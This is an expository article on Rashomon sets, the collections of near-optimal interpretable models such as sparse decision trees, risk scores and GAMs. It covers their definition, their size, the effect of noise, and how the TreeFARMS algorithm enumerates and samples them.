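# Computing Rashomon sets for decision trees, risk scores and generalized additive models

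## What a Rashomon set is

In statistics and machine learning, a Rashomon set is the collection of all models of one kind that fit a dataset almost as well as the best model of that kind. A model here is a rule that predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults or a tumour is malignant, from recorded features of each case. Most learning algorithms return a single model, but many datasets have a large number of others that predict about equally well, often by relying on different features. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) associates this mainly with noisy tabular data. An analyst who has the whole set, rather than one model, can check which of a model's traits are necessary to fit the data well and which are accidents of the algorithm. The analyst can also choose the member that is fairest or that best agrees with expert knowledge.

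### Breiman's observation

The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who borrowed it from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950). In the film, four witnesses to a violent incident report the same facts in court but give very different accounts of what happened. In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), Breiman used the film's title to describe how, in data analysis, a class of functions often contains many equations with about the same minimum error.

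Breiman's example is a linear regression that may use five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 five-variable subsets, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest residual sum of squares, the total squared gap between predictions and outcomes. Breiman wrote out three possible equations of that quality. Only variable 8 appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another, so which variables seem to matter depends on which equation is chosen. He found the same problem with decision trees, where removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights, it reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

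Citations differ on the date of the Rashomon effect. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) credits it to "Breiman, 1984", which its reference list identifies as *Classification and Regression Trees*, the book behind the CART algorithm for growing decision trees. Breiman's 2001 article is the better source. He introduces the term there with the words "What I call the Rashomon Effect", and both *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) trace it to that article. Breiman did not claim to have noticed the phenomenon first, and he quotes a 1989 textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder had already warned that data often point almost equally to several models.

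Breiman's remedy was to combine many competing models into one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, object that this may leave the same ambiguity among the combined models, since many different combinations may also fit the data well. The alternative is to keep all the good models and study them together, which requires exact definitions of "many" and "about equally good".

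### From the effect to a set

The *model class* is the stock of models that compete, for instance all decision trees that ask at most five questions in a row. The *training loss* measures how badly a model fits the data at hand; for trees it is usually the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong. The *complexity penalty* is a charge for size, and the *objective* is the sum of the two:

Obj(f) = loss(f) + λ · size(f)

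Here f is a model and λ is the price of one unit of size. The *best model*, f₀, is the one with the lowest objective in the class. The *tolerance*, ε, fixes how much worse than f₀ another model may be. In the fractional form that Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use, with F for the model class, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : Obj(f) ≤ (1 + ε) · Obj(f₀) }

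and the right-hand side of the inequality, (1 + ε) · Obj(f₀), is the *threshold*, θ. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set additively instead, and with the loss alone:

R = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f₀) + δ }

(They write θ for δ, but Xin and colleagues use θ for the threshold.) If both definitions use the same objective, they select the same models whenever δ = ε · Obj(f₀). They differ when the same setting is used on different datasets. A fractional tolerance of 0.05 allows an increase of 0.01 when the best objective is 0.20, but only 0.001 when it is 0.02, so the margin is much narrower for an easy prediction problem.

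Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, the penalty is 0.01 for every leaf (an endpoint of the tree, where it makes its prediction), the best objective is 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.05. The threshold is then 1.05 × 0.20 = 0.21. Heile and colleagues multiply everything by the number of cases, so the objective is measured in errors. The best tree then scores 200 and the threshold is 210. Each leaf adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, the same as ten errors, so an extra leaf improves the objective only if it corrects more than ten mistakes. The table shows this calculation for an invented class of six trees, first with this penalty and then with the penalty doubled.

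| Leaves | Errors | Objective, penalty 0.01 | In the set (≤ 210)? | Objective, penalty 0.02 | In the set (≤ 236.25)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 220 | no | 230 | yes |
| 2 | 185 | 205 | yes | 225 | yes, the best |
| 3 | 170 | 200 | yes, the best | 230 | yes |
| 4 | 165 | 205 | yes | 245 | no |
| 4 | 170 | 210 | yes | 250 | no |
| 6 | 155 | 215 | no | 275 | no |

At the lower penalty, the six-leaf tree makes the fewest errors but falls outside the set, because membership depends on the objective, not on accuracy alone. The four-leaf tree with 170 errors could be the best tree with one leaf split into two that both make the original leaf's prediction. Its objective is exactly at the threshold, so it is in the set. A Rashomon set can therefore contain models that have different structures but always make the same predictions.

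### Three classes of readable models

Any model class has Rashomon sets. Researchers have worked hardest to compute them for classes of simple models, which Rudin describes as small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

A *sparse decision tree* is a tree of yes/no questions with a fixed penalty, λ, for each leaf. In an invented example for breast lesions, the first question is whether the lesion's margin is circumscribed (sharply outlined). If it is, the tree predicts benign. If not, the second question is whether the patient is 60 or older, and the tree predicts malignant if so and benign otherwise. This tree has three leaves, so its penalty is 3λ. A continuous feature such as age must first be converted into yes/no features by choosing cut points, a step called *binarization*.

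A *risk score* is a sparse linear model with small integer points. The user adds up the points that apply and looks up the total in a table of probabilities. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, print two five-line cards that their algorithm produced from the same portion of a mammography dataset:

| Item | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | – |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
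| Circumscribed margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | – | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |

The cards are almost equally good at ranking patients. Their AUC, the chance that a model scores a random malignant case above a random benign one, is 0.853 for card A and 0.859 for card B on test data. But they can give the same patient noticeably different risks. A 50-year-old with an oval lesion whose margin is neither circumscribed nor spiculated gets a score of −2 on card A, a risk of 22.8%, and 1 on card B, a risk of 34.6%.

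The conversion from total to probability is

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total + intercept) / m))

where the intercept and the multiplier m are constants that the algorithm fits along with the points. Because the output is a probability, the training loss here is the logistic loss, which grows as a model assigns a lower probability to what actually happened. Liu and colleagues also handle complexity differently from the tree papers. They cap the number of features and confine the points to integers from −5 to 5. The limit on size is then part of the class, and the objective is the loss alone.

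Card B gives age a total of 0 points below 45, 1 point from 45 to 59 and 4 points from 60, which is a step function. A *generalized additive model* (GAM) adds up one such function for each feature, called its *shape function*, and converts the sum to a probability. Take an invented GAM for diabetes with an intercept of −0.5. Its glucose function is −1 below a reading of 120 and +1 from there up, and its age function is −0.5 below 40 and +0.5 from 40 up. A 50-year-old with a reading of 140 gets −0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 1, which the logistic formula converts to a risk of 73%. A 30-year-old with a reading of 100 gets −2, or a risk of 12%. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, use the logistic loss with two penalties, one on the heights of the steps and one on their number (two in the invented model, one in each function).

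These classes are readable because a person can see the whole of a model at once. In a tree, the reason for any prediction is the short path of answers that led to it. In a risk score, it is a sum that needs no calculator. Each shape function of a GAM depends on only one feature, so its plot shows everything that feature contributes to the score. A reader can therefore compare two members of the set and name the difference, for example that only one of two trees uses age. Breiman could count 32 solutions of his neural network, but no one could have compared them this way by reading their weights.

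Each model in a Rashomon set may be readable, but the set can be too large to read in full. Xin and colleagues mention one setting in which it held 10¹² trees. That set is still finite, as it always is for trees with a depth limit and a fixed list of yes/no features. The models in a GAM's Rashomon set can't be listed even in principle, because the step heights are real numbers and the set is a continuous region.

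### What moves the boundary

Raising the tolerance ε raises the threshold, which can add models to the set but never removes any, so the set for a smaller ε always lies inside the set for a larger one. At ε = 0, the set contains only the best model and any that tie with it. In the worked example, a tolerance of 0.10 would raise the threshold from 210 to 220, and the set would include all six trees.

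Changing the penalty changes the objective of every model and can change which one is best. When the penalty in the table doubles, the two-leaf tree becomes the best and the threshold moves to 236.25. Both four-leaf trees drop out and the single leaf, previously too inaccurate, comes in, so neither set contains the other. A heavier penalty shifts the set toward small trees. Because there are far fewer small trees than large ones, it usually shrinks the set too, but the definition does not guarantee this.

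A higher depth limit enlarges the class. If no deeper tree improves on the best objective, the threshold does not change, and the set keeps all its members and may gain more. If a deeper tree lowers the best objective from 0.20 to 0.18, the threshold at ε = 0.05 falls to 0.189 and the old best tree is no longer a member. Semenova and colleagues measured the effect of enlarging the class on 52 datasets, using trees of increasing depth for classification and polynomials of increasing degree for regression. At first the loss of the best model fell, while the Rashomon ratio (the share of the whole class that belongs to the set) rose or held roughly steady. Then the loss levelled off and the ratio dropped, as the class grew faster than the set. With a leaf penalty, raising the depth limit eventually has no effect. If the penalty is 0.01 per leaf and the threshold is 0.21, a tree with more than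 21 leaves cannot be a member even if it makes no errors. A tree of depth d has at least d + 1 leaves, so raising the limit above 20 does not change the set.

A statement about "all good models" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class, the objective and the tolerance. Even if every depth-2 tree in a Rashomon set uses a patient's age, a depth-3 tree might do equally well without it. If binarization offers age only as "60 or over", no member can split at 45, even if that would be a useful cut point. Any summary computed from the set, such as model class reliance (the range of a feature's importance across the set), depends on the same choices. Members are judged against the best model in the class, so if that model predicts poorly, the others do too. The definition refers only to the training data, so how wide a tolerance the data can justify is a separate statistical question.

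### Recall and precision

Many algorithms only approximate the Rashomon set, and recall and precision measure how close the approximation is. *Recall* is the share of the true set that the algorithm finds. *Precision* is the share of the models it returns that belong to the true set. If the true set has 1,000 trees and an algorithm returns 900, of which 855 are in the true set, its recall is 85.5% and its precision is 95%.

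For trees, precision is easy to ensure by computing the objective of each returned tree and discarding those above the threshold, which is why Heile and colleagues report recall for their approximate tree algorithm. With a fractional tolerance, however, the threshold depends on the best objective, and a method that misses the best tree will set the threshold too high and may keep trees outside the true set. Recall is harder to measure because it requires the true set, so researchers can measure it only on datasets where an exact algorithm can finish.

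For a continuous set, precision and recall are shares of volume. Zhong and colleagues estimate precision by drawing 10,000 points from their approximation and computing the objective of each. They do not know the volume of the true set, so they do not measure recall directly. Instead, they rescale competing approximations to equal volume, so that the one with higher precision also has higher recall.

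Missing members can make a reported range of explanations too narrow, and false members can make it too wide. Recall weights every member equally, so a method with 99% recall may still have missed the one tree that doesn't use a feature all the others depend on.

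## How large the sets are and why finding them is hard

To compute a Rashomon set, an algorithm must search a model class that is often too large to check model by model, write out a set that can contain billions of models, and fit that set into memory. These difficulties do not always occur together. When Xin and colleagues tested TreeFARMS, their exact algorithm for trees, on voting records from the US Congress, it took 17 seconds to establish that the set held a single tree. On Monk2, a small artificial dataset, it took 46 seconds and found about 10⁸ trees.

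### Counting the candidates

Let N(d, p) be the number of trees that ask at most d questions in a row about p yes/no features. A tree of depth 0 is a single leaf. It predicts the commoner outcome among the cases that reach it, so there is only one such tree:

N(0, p) = 1

N(d, p) = 1 + p · N(d − 1, p − 1)²

The 1 in the second line counts the tree that stops immediately. Any other tree starts with one of p questions, and each answer leads to a subtree with one fewer level and one fewer feature to ask about, because repeating a question on the same path is pointless. The number of possible subtrees is squared because any left subtree can go with any right subtree.

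With 10 features, the formula gives 11 trees for depth 1, 1,001 for depth 2, 5,329,001 for depth 3, and about 5.6 × 10¹³ for depth 4. With 20 features, it gives 8.4 × 10¹⁸ for depth 4, the figure Heile and colleagues quote. At a million trees per second, checking all the trees for depth 4 would take nearly two years with 10 features and about 265,000 years with 20. Twenty features is few after binarization, since a single continuous measurement with 20 cut points produces that many.

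For depth 4 and 10 features, Xin and colleagues print a count of 9.3 × 10²⁰, much higher than the recurrence gives. Their source is *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019), whose formula builds trees level by level. It treats n questions on one level as leaving 2ⁿ places for questions on the next, but they leave only 2n. The two expressions agree when n is 1 or 2, so the counts for depths 1 to 3 are right, except that they omit the tree with a single leaf. A depth-4 tree can have four questions on its third level, and the formula then allows 16 places below them instead of eight. Replacing 2ⁿ with 2n lowers the count to 5.6 × 10¹³. A thousand processors, each checking a million trees per second, would take about 16 hours to check that many trees, but some 30,000 years to check the printed number.

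There are fewer possible risk scores. Five features can be chosen from 50 in 2,118,760 ways, and each chosen feature can take any of the ten non-zero integers from −5 to 5, which makes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ combinations. Each combination still needs an intercept and a multiplier. Rounding the best real-valued coefficients avoids this search but can miss the best risk score.

Because step heights are real numbers, a GAM's Rashomon set is infinite, so researchers measure its volume instead of counting its models. They treat each step height as a coordinate, so a model with ten steps is a point in ten-dimensional space, and the Rashomon set is a region around the best model (an ellipsoid, if the objective is quadratic). Volumes are harder to interpret than counts. Halving the region's width in all ten directions divides its volume by 1,024, and volumes for models with different numbers of steps can't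 be compared, just as a length can't be compared with an area. Semenova and colleagues also warn that describing the same models with different parameters can increase or decrease the volume.

### Hardness, output and storage

An algorithm can rule out many trees without looking at them, but there is a limit to how much this can help. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing an optimal binary decision tree is NP-complete. Finding even one best tree is therefore NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP. Since a Rashomon set always contains the best tree, computing the set exactly is at least as hard.

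This describes the worst case when problems can grow without limit. If the depth is fixed at 4, the recurrence is a polynomial in the number of features, but of degree 15. The problem is hard partly because the shape of the tree is unknown in advance. Hu and colleagues point out that a tree with eight leaves can have 429 shapes, only one of which is perfectly balanced, so algorithms that search only balanced trees solve a much easier problem.

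Because the set can be enormous, it is fairer to measure an algorithm's work per tree in the set than to measure its total running time against the size of the input, as computer scientists usually do. Even an ideal algorithm that wrote out a million trees per second would need more than 11 days for a set of 10¹² trees. Heile and colleagues prove that the work per tree is polynomial for their approximate algorithm, provided that the fast tree-building routine inside it is also polynomial. The exact algorithms can need exponential time per tree in the worst case. In practice, the rates vary widely even for a single algorithm. TreeFARMS produced 2.28 million trees per second on Monk2 but only 21 per second on the FICO credit-risk data, where it ran for more than an hour.

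Storing the trees is a problem even after the search has found them. At ten bytes per tree, 10¹² trees would fill ten terabytes. But the trees in a set have many parts in common. If a question leaves 1,000 acceptable subtrees on each side and every pairing stays within the threshold, there are a million trees, but a program can store just the 2,000 subtrees and combine them on demand. TreeFARMS relies on this kind of sharing.

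### A tiny share of a huge class

The Rashomon ratio, the set's share of its model class by number or by volume, can be tiny. Semenova and colleagues estimated it on 38 classification datasets for trees of depth 7, allowing error rates at most five percentage points above the lowest reached by any of five standard algorithms. Because trees drawn at random would almost never qualify, they used importance sampling. For each split of the data, they drew 250,000 trees, chose leaf labels that fit the training data, and weighted the results to correct for the bias this introduced. They call ratios of around 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸% large and ratios of 10⁻⁴⁰% or less small.

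The ratio is probably this small largely because of how the class is counted. A full tree of depth 7 has 128 leaves. If each leaf may predict either outcome, every arrangement of questions has 2¹²⁸ possible labellings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If only one of them fits the data well, the ratio cannot exceed 3 × 10⁻³⁷%, however good the questions are. The recurrence above counts one labelling per arrangement and would give a far higher ratio for the same data. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing datasets within one class than as an absolute figure. Semenova and colleagues also note that correlated features or an overly broad class can make it artificially small. They found that wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms, which ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees, had similar accuracy. The algorithms sometimes had similar accuracy on datasets with small ratios too.

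A Rashomon set can be enormous even when it is a tiny fraction of the model class. The COMPAS dataset records whether 6,907 people were arrested again within two years of their release. For this dataset, Xin and colleagues report 10¹² near-optimal trees with a leaf penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%. They used 12 yes/no features, for which the recurrence gives 1.2 × 10³⁰ trees of depth 5 or less. In a class of that size, 10¹² trees would be less than one in 10¹⁸.

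The size of the set also depends steeply on the tolerance. If a class is flexible enough to produce every possible pattern of predictions on 100 cases, its best model makes no errors. A tolerance of five errors then admits about 79 million patterns, and a tolerance of ten admits 19 trillion, almost 250,000 times as many. In the smaller set, 95% of the patterns make exactly five errors. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for classes without restrictions: the set grows very quickly with the tolerance, and on large datasets the average member performs nearly as badly as the tolerance allows. A model drawn at random from such a set is therefore likely to perform closer to the threshold than to the best model.

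### Noisy labels

Some datasets admit far more good models than others, and one likely reason is noise in the labels, the outcomes to be predicted. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets. They repeated this 25 times at each noise level, recomputing the Rashomon set of sparse trees of depth 4 each time. On average, the number of trees in the set rose with the noise, and so did the Rashomon ratio, because the class of trees stayed the same.

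A short calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a model has an error rate L and each label flips with probability ρ. The model now errs if it was wrong and the label stayed, or if it was right and the label flipped, so its expected error rate is

(1 − ρ) · L + ρ · (1 − L) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · L

The gap between any two models therefore shrinks to 1 − 2ρ times its original size. If a quarter of the labels flip, a model that was eight percentage points worse than the best is only four points worse, which puts it within an additive tolerance of five points. With a fractional tolerance, noise also widens the margin itself, because it raises the best objective.

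Semenova and colleagues also describe how noise can raise the Rashomon ratio indirectly, through the analyst's choices. Noise makes a model's loss more variable, so performance on new data falls further below performance on the training data. An analyst who notices this during validation switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees, in which good models made up a larger share on the 19 datasets tested. The ratio rises because the class is smaller, so the number of good models need not increase. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger sets rests mostly on experiments. It may also fail for other losses. Under the exponential loss, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, a single misclassified outlier could keep the set small.

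### Different trees, same function

A Rashomon set contains fewer different rules than trees. The breast-lesion tree described earlier splits on the margin first, and on age only if the margin is not circumscribed. A tree that splits on age first can apply the same rule. Both trees have three leaves and make the same errors, so their objectives are equal and any set that contains one also contains the other.

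McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call this predictive equivalence. To detect it, they write each tree as a logical formula that lists the combinations of answers leading to each prediction, then reduce the formula to its shortest form. Trees that make the same prediction for every possible input should end up with the same formula. The researchers applied this test to sets of trees of depth 3 or less, with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and an additive tolerance of 0.02. The counts are averages over five portions of each dataset.

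| Dataset | All trees | Without trivial splits | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |
| Coupon use | 666 | 136 | 55 |

A trivial split is a last question whose two answers lead to the same prediction. Each one adds only the leaf penalty to the tree's objective, so with a tolerance of 0.02 the best tree can have two of them added and remain in the set. After trivial splits are removed, merging the remaining equivalent trees removes another 40% to 61%. Only 8% to 20% of the original trees represent distinct functions.

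*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) accepts that such duplication is common but criticizes the test, because the procedure that shortens the formulas can take exponential time and memory in the worst case and may give wrong answers unless the implementation meets certain conditions. The running time is unlikely to matter for trees as small as depth 3.

Duplicates can be useful, since the order of a tree's questions can matter in practice. If a patient's age is unknown and the lesion is circumscribed, the margin-first tree still gives a prediction, but a user of the age-first tree can't answer its first question. However, duplicates distort statistics. If 60% of the trees in a set use a feature, the share of distinct rules that use it may be quite different. Risk scores can have duplicates too, because doubling all the points, the intercept and the multiplier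 gives a different card with the same risks.

### Why resampling falls short

A simpler way to collect good models is to run an ordinary algorithm many times on slightly different data. Xin and colleagues compared this approach with full enumeration, using a tolerance of 10% on most datasets. Random forests and CART grew trees on resampled data, choosing one question at a time. GOSDT, an algorithm that finds a provably best tree, ran on random samples three-quarters the size of the dataset. They also set BART, a Bayesian method that draws trees according to how plausible they are given the data, to draw one tree at a time. Every method had about as much time as enumeration took.

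On Monk2, BART produced 488 distinct trees in 46 seconds, while enumeration produced about 10⁸. Most of BART's trees were not in the Rashomon set. The next table gives rough estimates of how many members each method found, calculated by multiplying the published rates by the running times.

| Dataset | Enumeration | BART | Random forest | CART, resampled | GOSDT, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
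| Monk2 | 106,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| COMPAS | 265,000 | under 1 | 206 | 136 | 6 |
| FICO credit risk | 81,000 | under 20 | 12,400 | 200 | under 20 |
| Congressional votes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Such methods found only a tiny fraction of the set on Monk2 and COMPAS, but random forests recovered about 15% of the members on the FICO data, and three of the four methods found the set's only member on the voting records. Xin and colleagues' conclusion that these methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the set is therefore too strong as a general statement.

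Resampling scales poorly to larger sets because each run or draw yields at most one tree. Collecting 10⁸ members would take at least 10⁸ runs even if no tree were repeated, and many are. GOSDT tends to return the same best tree from different samples, and when it returns another, that tree is often too poor on the full data to qualify. BART also draws trees by their posterior probability rather than by the objective that defines the set. A faster algorithm is not enough to solve the problem. Heile and colleagues resampled the data for a fast single-tree algorithm and recovered far less of the set than when they used a version of the same algorithm to guide a systematic search.

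## Exact enumeration of sparse decision trees

TreeFARMS, short for "Trees FAst RashoMon Sets", was the first algorithm to find every member of a Rashomon set of sparse decision trees on real datasets. Xin and colleagues built it by modifying GOSDT, which finds a single best tree and proves that no other tree has a lower objective. TreeFARMS works in four steps:

1. Run GOSDT to find the best objective.
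2. Multiply that objective by 1 + ε to get the threshold, θ.
3. Search again, discarding only the parts of the search space that cannot contain a tree at or below θ.
4. Extract every tree within the threshold from the subproblems that the second search recorded.

The first search is necessary because the threshold depends on the best objective. A user who already has a threshold can enter it directly, according to the software's PyPI documentation page, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees (TreeFARMS)*.

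### Subproblems instead of trees

GOSDT (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020, *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*) searches over subproblems rather than whole trees. A subproblem is the group of data points that reach one node. The best subtree for that group is the same whichever questions led there, so GOSDT identifies each group by its data points and solves it once. An older solver, DL8.5, identified each group by the answers on the path, so it repeated the work whenever different answers selected the same points. If the user sets a depth limit, the best subtree also depends on how much depth remains.

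This makes the search far smaller. With 10 features and a depth limit of 4, there are about 5.6 × 10¹³ trees. But each node is reached by answering questions about at most four features, and there are only 4,521 possible sets of answers.

For every subproblem, GOSDT keeps a lower and an upper bound on the objective of its best subtree. The upper bound starts as the objective of a single leaf. The lower bound starts as the penalty for one leaf plus the errors that no tree could avoid. Each question divides the subproblem into two smaller ones, whose bounds are added to give bounds for that question. GOSDT takes the lowest sums across all questions as the subproblem's new bounds and passes any change up to the subproblems that depend on it. It stops when the two bounds for the whole dataset are equal. By then it has built a dependency graph, a record of the subproblems and the links between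 them, which TreeFARMS reads in its fourth step.

### The rules that TreeFARMS switches off

Some of GOSDT's pruning rules rely on limits that apply to every tree, and these also work for a Rashomon set. Others rely on properties of the best tree, so they are safe when searching for a single best tree but can remove trees that are only slightly worse. Xin and colleagues disable two of the second kind, both of which determine when GOSDT stops splitting a subproblem.

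The incremental accuracy rule applies when the upper and lower bounds differ by no more than λ, the penalty for one leaf. The difference is the most that further splitting could reduce the error, and any split adds at least one leaf. Suppose there are 100 data points, λ is 0.02 and a leaf makes three errors, two of them unavoidable. Splitting the leaf can remove at most one error, which lowers the objective by 0.01 but adds at least 0.02 in penalty, so an optimal tree would never include the split. However, if the best objective is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.22, splitting this leaf in an optimal tree to remove the avoidable error could give a tree with an objective of 0.21, which is still in the Rashomon set. GOSDT would miss that tree because the rule excludes the split.

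The leaf accuracy rule stops the splitting when the upper bound is at most 2λ. Any split produces at least two leaves, which have a total penalty of at least 2λ, so it can't improve on the single leaf. The same objection applies, because a member of the Rashomon set need not be an improvement. This rule is a quick special case of the first, because the lower bound is never less than λ, so an upper bound of at most 2λ exceeds it by at most λ.

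TreeFARMS also changes GOSDT's pruning rule. GOSDT discards a partial tree if its lower bound is no better than the best objective found so far, which falls as the search proceeds. TreeFARMS instead compares the bound with a fixed threshold θ and discards the partial tree only if the bound is strictly higher, so it keeps trees whose objective is exactly θ.

### Pruning against the threshold

A partly built tree has finished leaves, which this branch of the search will not split again, and unfinished leaves, which it may. The *basic lower bound* assumes that the unfinished leaves will eventually make no errors at all:

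b = (errors in finished leaves) / n + λ · H

Here n is the number of data points and H is the number of leaves so far. If b exceeds θ, neither this tree nor any extension of it can be in the Rashomon set, because extending the tree keeps the errors in the finished leaves and can only increase the penalty.

The assumption of no further errors is often too generous. If eight patients have identical features, and five have malignant lesions and three benign ones, every tree gives all eight the same prediction and gets at least three wrong. The *equivalent points bound* adds up these unavoidable errors over all the groups of identical points in the unfinished leaves:

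B = b + (unavoidable errors in unfinished leaves) / n

Binarization makes such groups common. The 12 features that Xin and colleagues use for COMPAS are sex, four age cut-offs, three facts about juvenile offences and four categories of prior offences. These features allow at most 2 × 5 × 8 × 4 = 320 combinations, and the dataset has 6,907 people, so on average more than 20 people share each combination.

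Suppose there are 100 points, the penalty per leaf λ is 0.02 and the threshold θ is 0.22. A partial tree has two finished leaves, which make 12 errors between them, and one unfinished leaf, which contains at least 5 unavoidable errors. The basic bound is 0.12 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.18, which is within the threshold. The equivalent points bound adds 0.05 for the unavoidable errors, which brings the total to 0.23. This exceeds the threshold, so TreeFARMS prunes this branch of the search without trying any further splits.

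If the unfinished leaf had only 3 unavoidable errors, B would be 0.21 and the search would keep the tree. But any extension would add at least one leaf, which would raise the bound to at least 0.23. The *one-split lookahead* checks for this in advance and drops all the extensions if B + λ exceeds θ. The tree itself may still be a member of the Rashomon set. In this example it qualifies if its third leaf makes at most 4 errors, since 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.22.

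The *subtree bound* applies the same reasoning to the two sides of a question. If the left side has an objective of at least 0.10 and the right side at least 0.13, any tree that begins with this question has an objective of at least 0.23. This exceeds the threshold for the Rashomon set, so TreeFARMS can rule out every combination of left and right subtrees. It applies this check at every level, and Xin and colleagues credit the check with much of the reduction in the search.

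### Extracting the trees

The extraction starts with the whole dataset and a budget equal to θ. If a single leaf fits the budget, TreeFARMS records it. The algorithm then tries each question, skips those that the subtree bound excludes, and gives each side a budget equal to the current budget minus the other side's lower bound. For example, with a budget of 0.40 and a lower bound of 0.10 on each side, either side may use up to 0.30. The algorithm then repeats the procedure on each side.

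Two subtrees can each fit their own budget and still exceed the limit together. In this example, a left subtree at 0.30 and a right subtree at 0.20 both fit, but their sum of 0.50 is too high. TreeFARMS therefore checks each sum before it records a pair. It also stores the largest budget for which it has solved each subproblem. If it meets the subproblem again with the same or a smaller budget, it reuses the result, but a larger budget requires a new extraction.

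Two conventions exclude some trees from the enumeration. Each leaf predicts the more common outcome among its data points, so a tree with a leaf that predicts the less common one is left out even if its objective is low enough. The extraction also skips trivial splits, whose two leaves make the same prediction. The PyPI page lists this as a default that the user can turn off.

### The Model Set

TreeFARMS stores the trees in what Xin and colleagues call a *Model Set*, which groups subtrees that cover the same data points and have the same objective, instead of writing out each tree separately. A group for a leaf stores the prediction and the number of errors of each kind. Any other group stores a list of questions and, for each question, pairs of references to a left group and a right group.

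Xin and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of ten points, a threshold of 0.40 and one question at the root. On the left there are three groups: L1 is a leaf with an objective of 0.30, L2 holds two subtrees at 0.20, and L3 holds two at 0.10. On the right, R1 is a leaf at 0.20 and R2 holds two subtrees at 0.10. That makes five possible left sides and three possible right sides, or 15 trees. TreeFARMS has to check only six sums:

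| Pair | Objective | Trees it represents |
|---|---|---|
| L3 and R2 | 0.20 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| L2 and R2 | 0.30 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| L3 and R1 | 0.30 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| L1 and R2 | 0.40 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| L2 and R1 | 0.40 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| L1 and R1 | 0.50 | above the threshold |

Five stored pairs represent 14 trees, which fall into three new groups with objectives of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. If this dataset were one side of a larger tree, the next level up would refer to these three groups instead of the 14 separate trees, so the saving multiplies with every level.

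Grouping by objective works well because the objective can take only a limited number of values. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, a best score of 200 and a threshold of 210, scores and penalties are whole numbers of errors. The trees for the whole dataset therefore form at most 11 groups, one for each score from 200 to 210, even if there are billions of trees. This would not work for a loss that can take any real value, such as the logistic loss, because two subtrees would rarely have exactly the same objective.

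Once the set is in this form, an analyst can search it for trees with particular properties. For Monk2, with a leaf penalty of 0.025 and a tolerance of 20%, Xin and colleagues picked out the ten trees with the lowest objectives, the five smallest trees with an accuracy above 0.7, and the trees that used one feature but not two others. The ten best trees had diverse structures, and the trees in the set began with many different questions, so an analyst who looked only at the best tree might wrongly think its first question was indispensable.

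### Drawing trees at random

If a set is too large to unpack, an analyst can draw a random sample from it. TreeFARMS supports this by storing the number of trees in each group and under each question within the group. These counts give every tree its own number, so the program can build any tree from its number without listing the ones before it.

If the 14 trees are numbered in the order of the table, trees 1 to 4 have an objective of 0.20, trees 5 to 10 have 0.30 and trees 11 to 14 have 0.40. A random number of 10 selects the sixth tree in the middle group. The pair L2 and R2 accounts for the first four trees in that group, so the sixth is the second of the two trees from L3 and R1. It consists of the second subtree in L3 and the leaf R1. If either side contained further groups, the program would use their counts in the same way until it reached the leaves.

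Every tree has exactly one number, so every tree is equally likely. Choosing one of the three groups at random, and then a tree within it, would instead give each tree at 0.20 a 1 in 12 chance and each tree at 0.30 a 1 in 18 chance.

Sampling removes the need to store complete trees, but the Model Set must still fit in memory. With 10,000 draws, an analyst can estimate the share of trees that use a feature to within about one percentage point, however large the set is. The same sample would almost certainly miss a single exceptional tree among 10¹². Xin and colleagues found that sampling a quarter of the set was usually enough to estimate the highest and lowest importance of each feature, but a quarter of a set of 10¹² trees is 250 billion trees.

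### Run times and memory

Xin and colleagues timed TreeFARMS on a 48-core server with a 200-gigabyte memory limit. The next table gives their times for eight datasets at a tolerance of 10%. The tree counts are again estimates from the published rates. Bar, Bar-7, Coffee House and the two restaurant datasets come from a survey that asked people whether they would accept a coupon.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes/no features | Leaf penalty | Seconds | Trees found |
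|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Evaluation | 1,728 | 15 | 0.005 | 208 | 21,000 |
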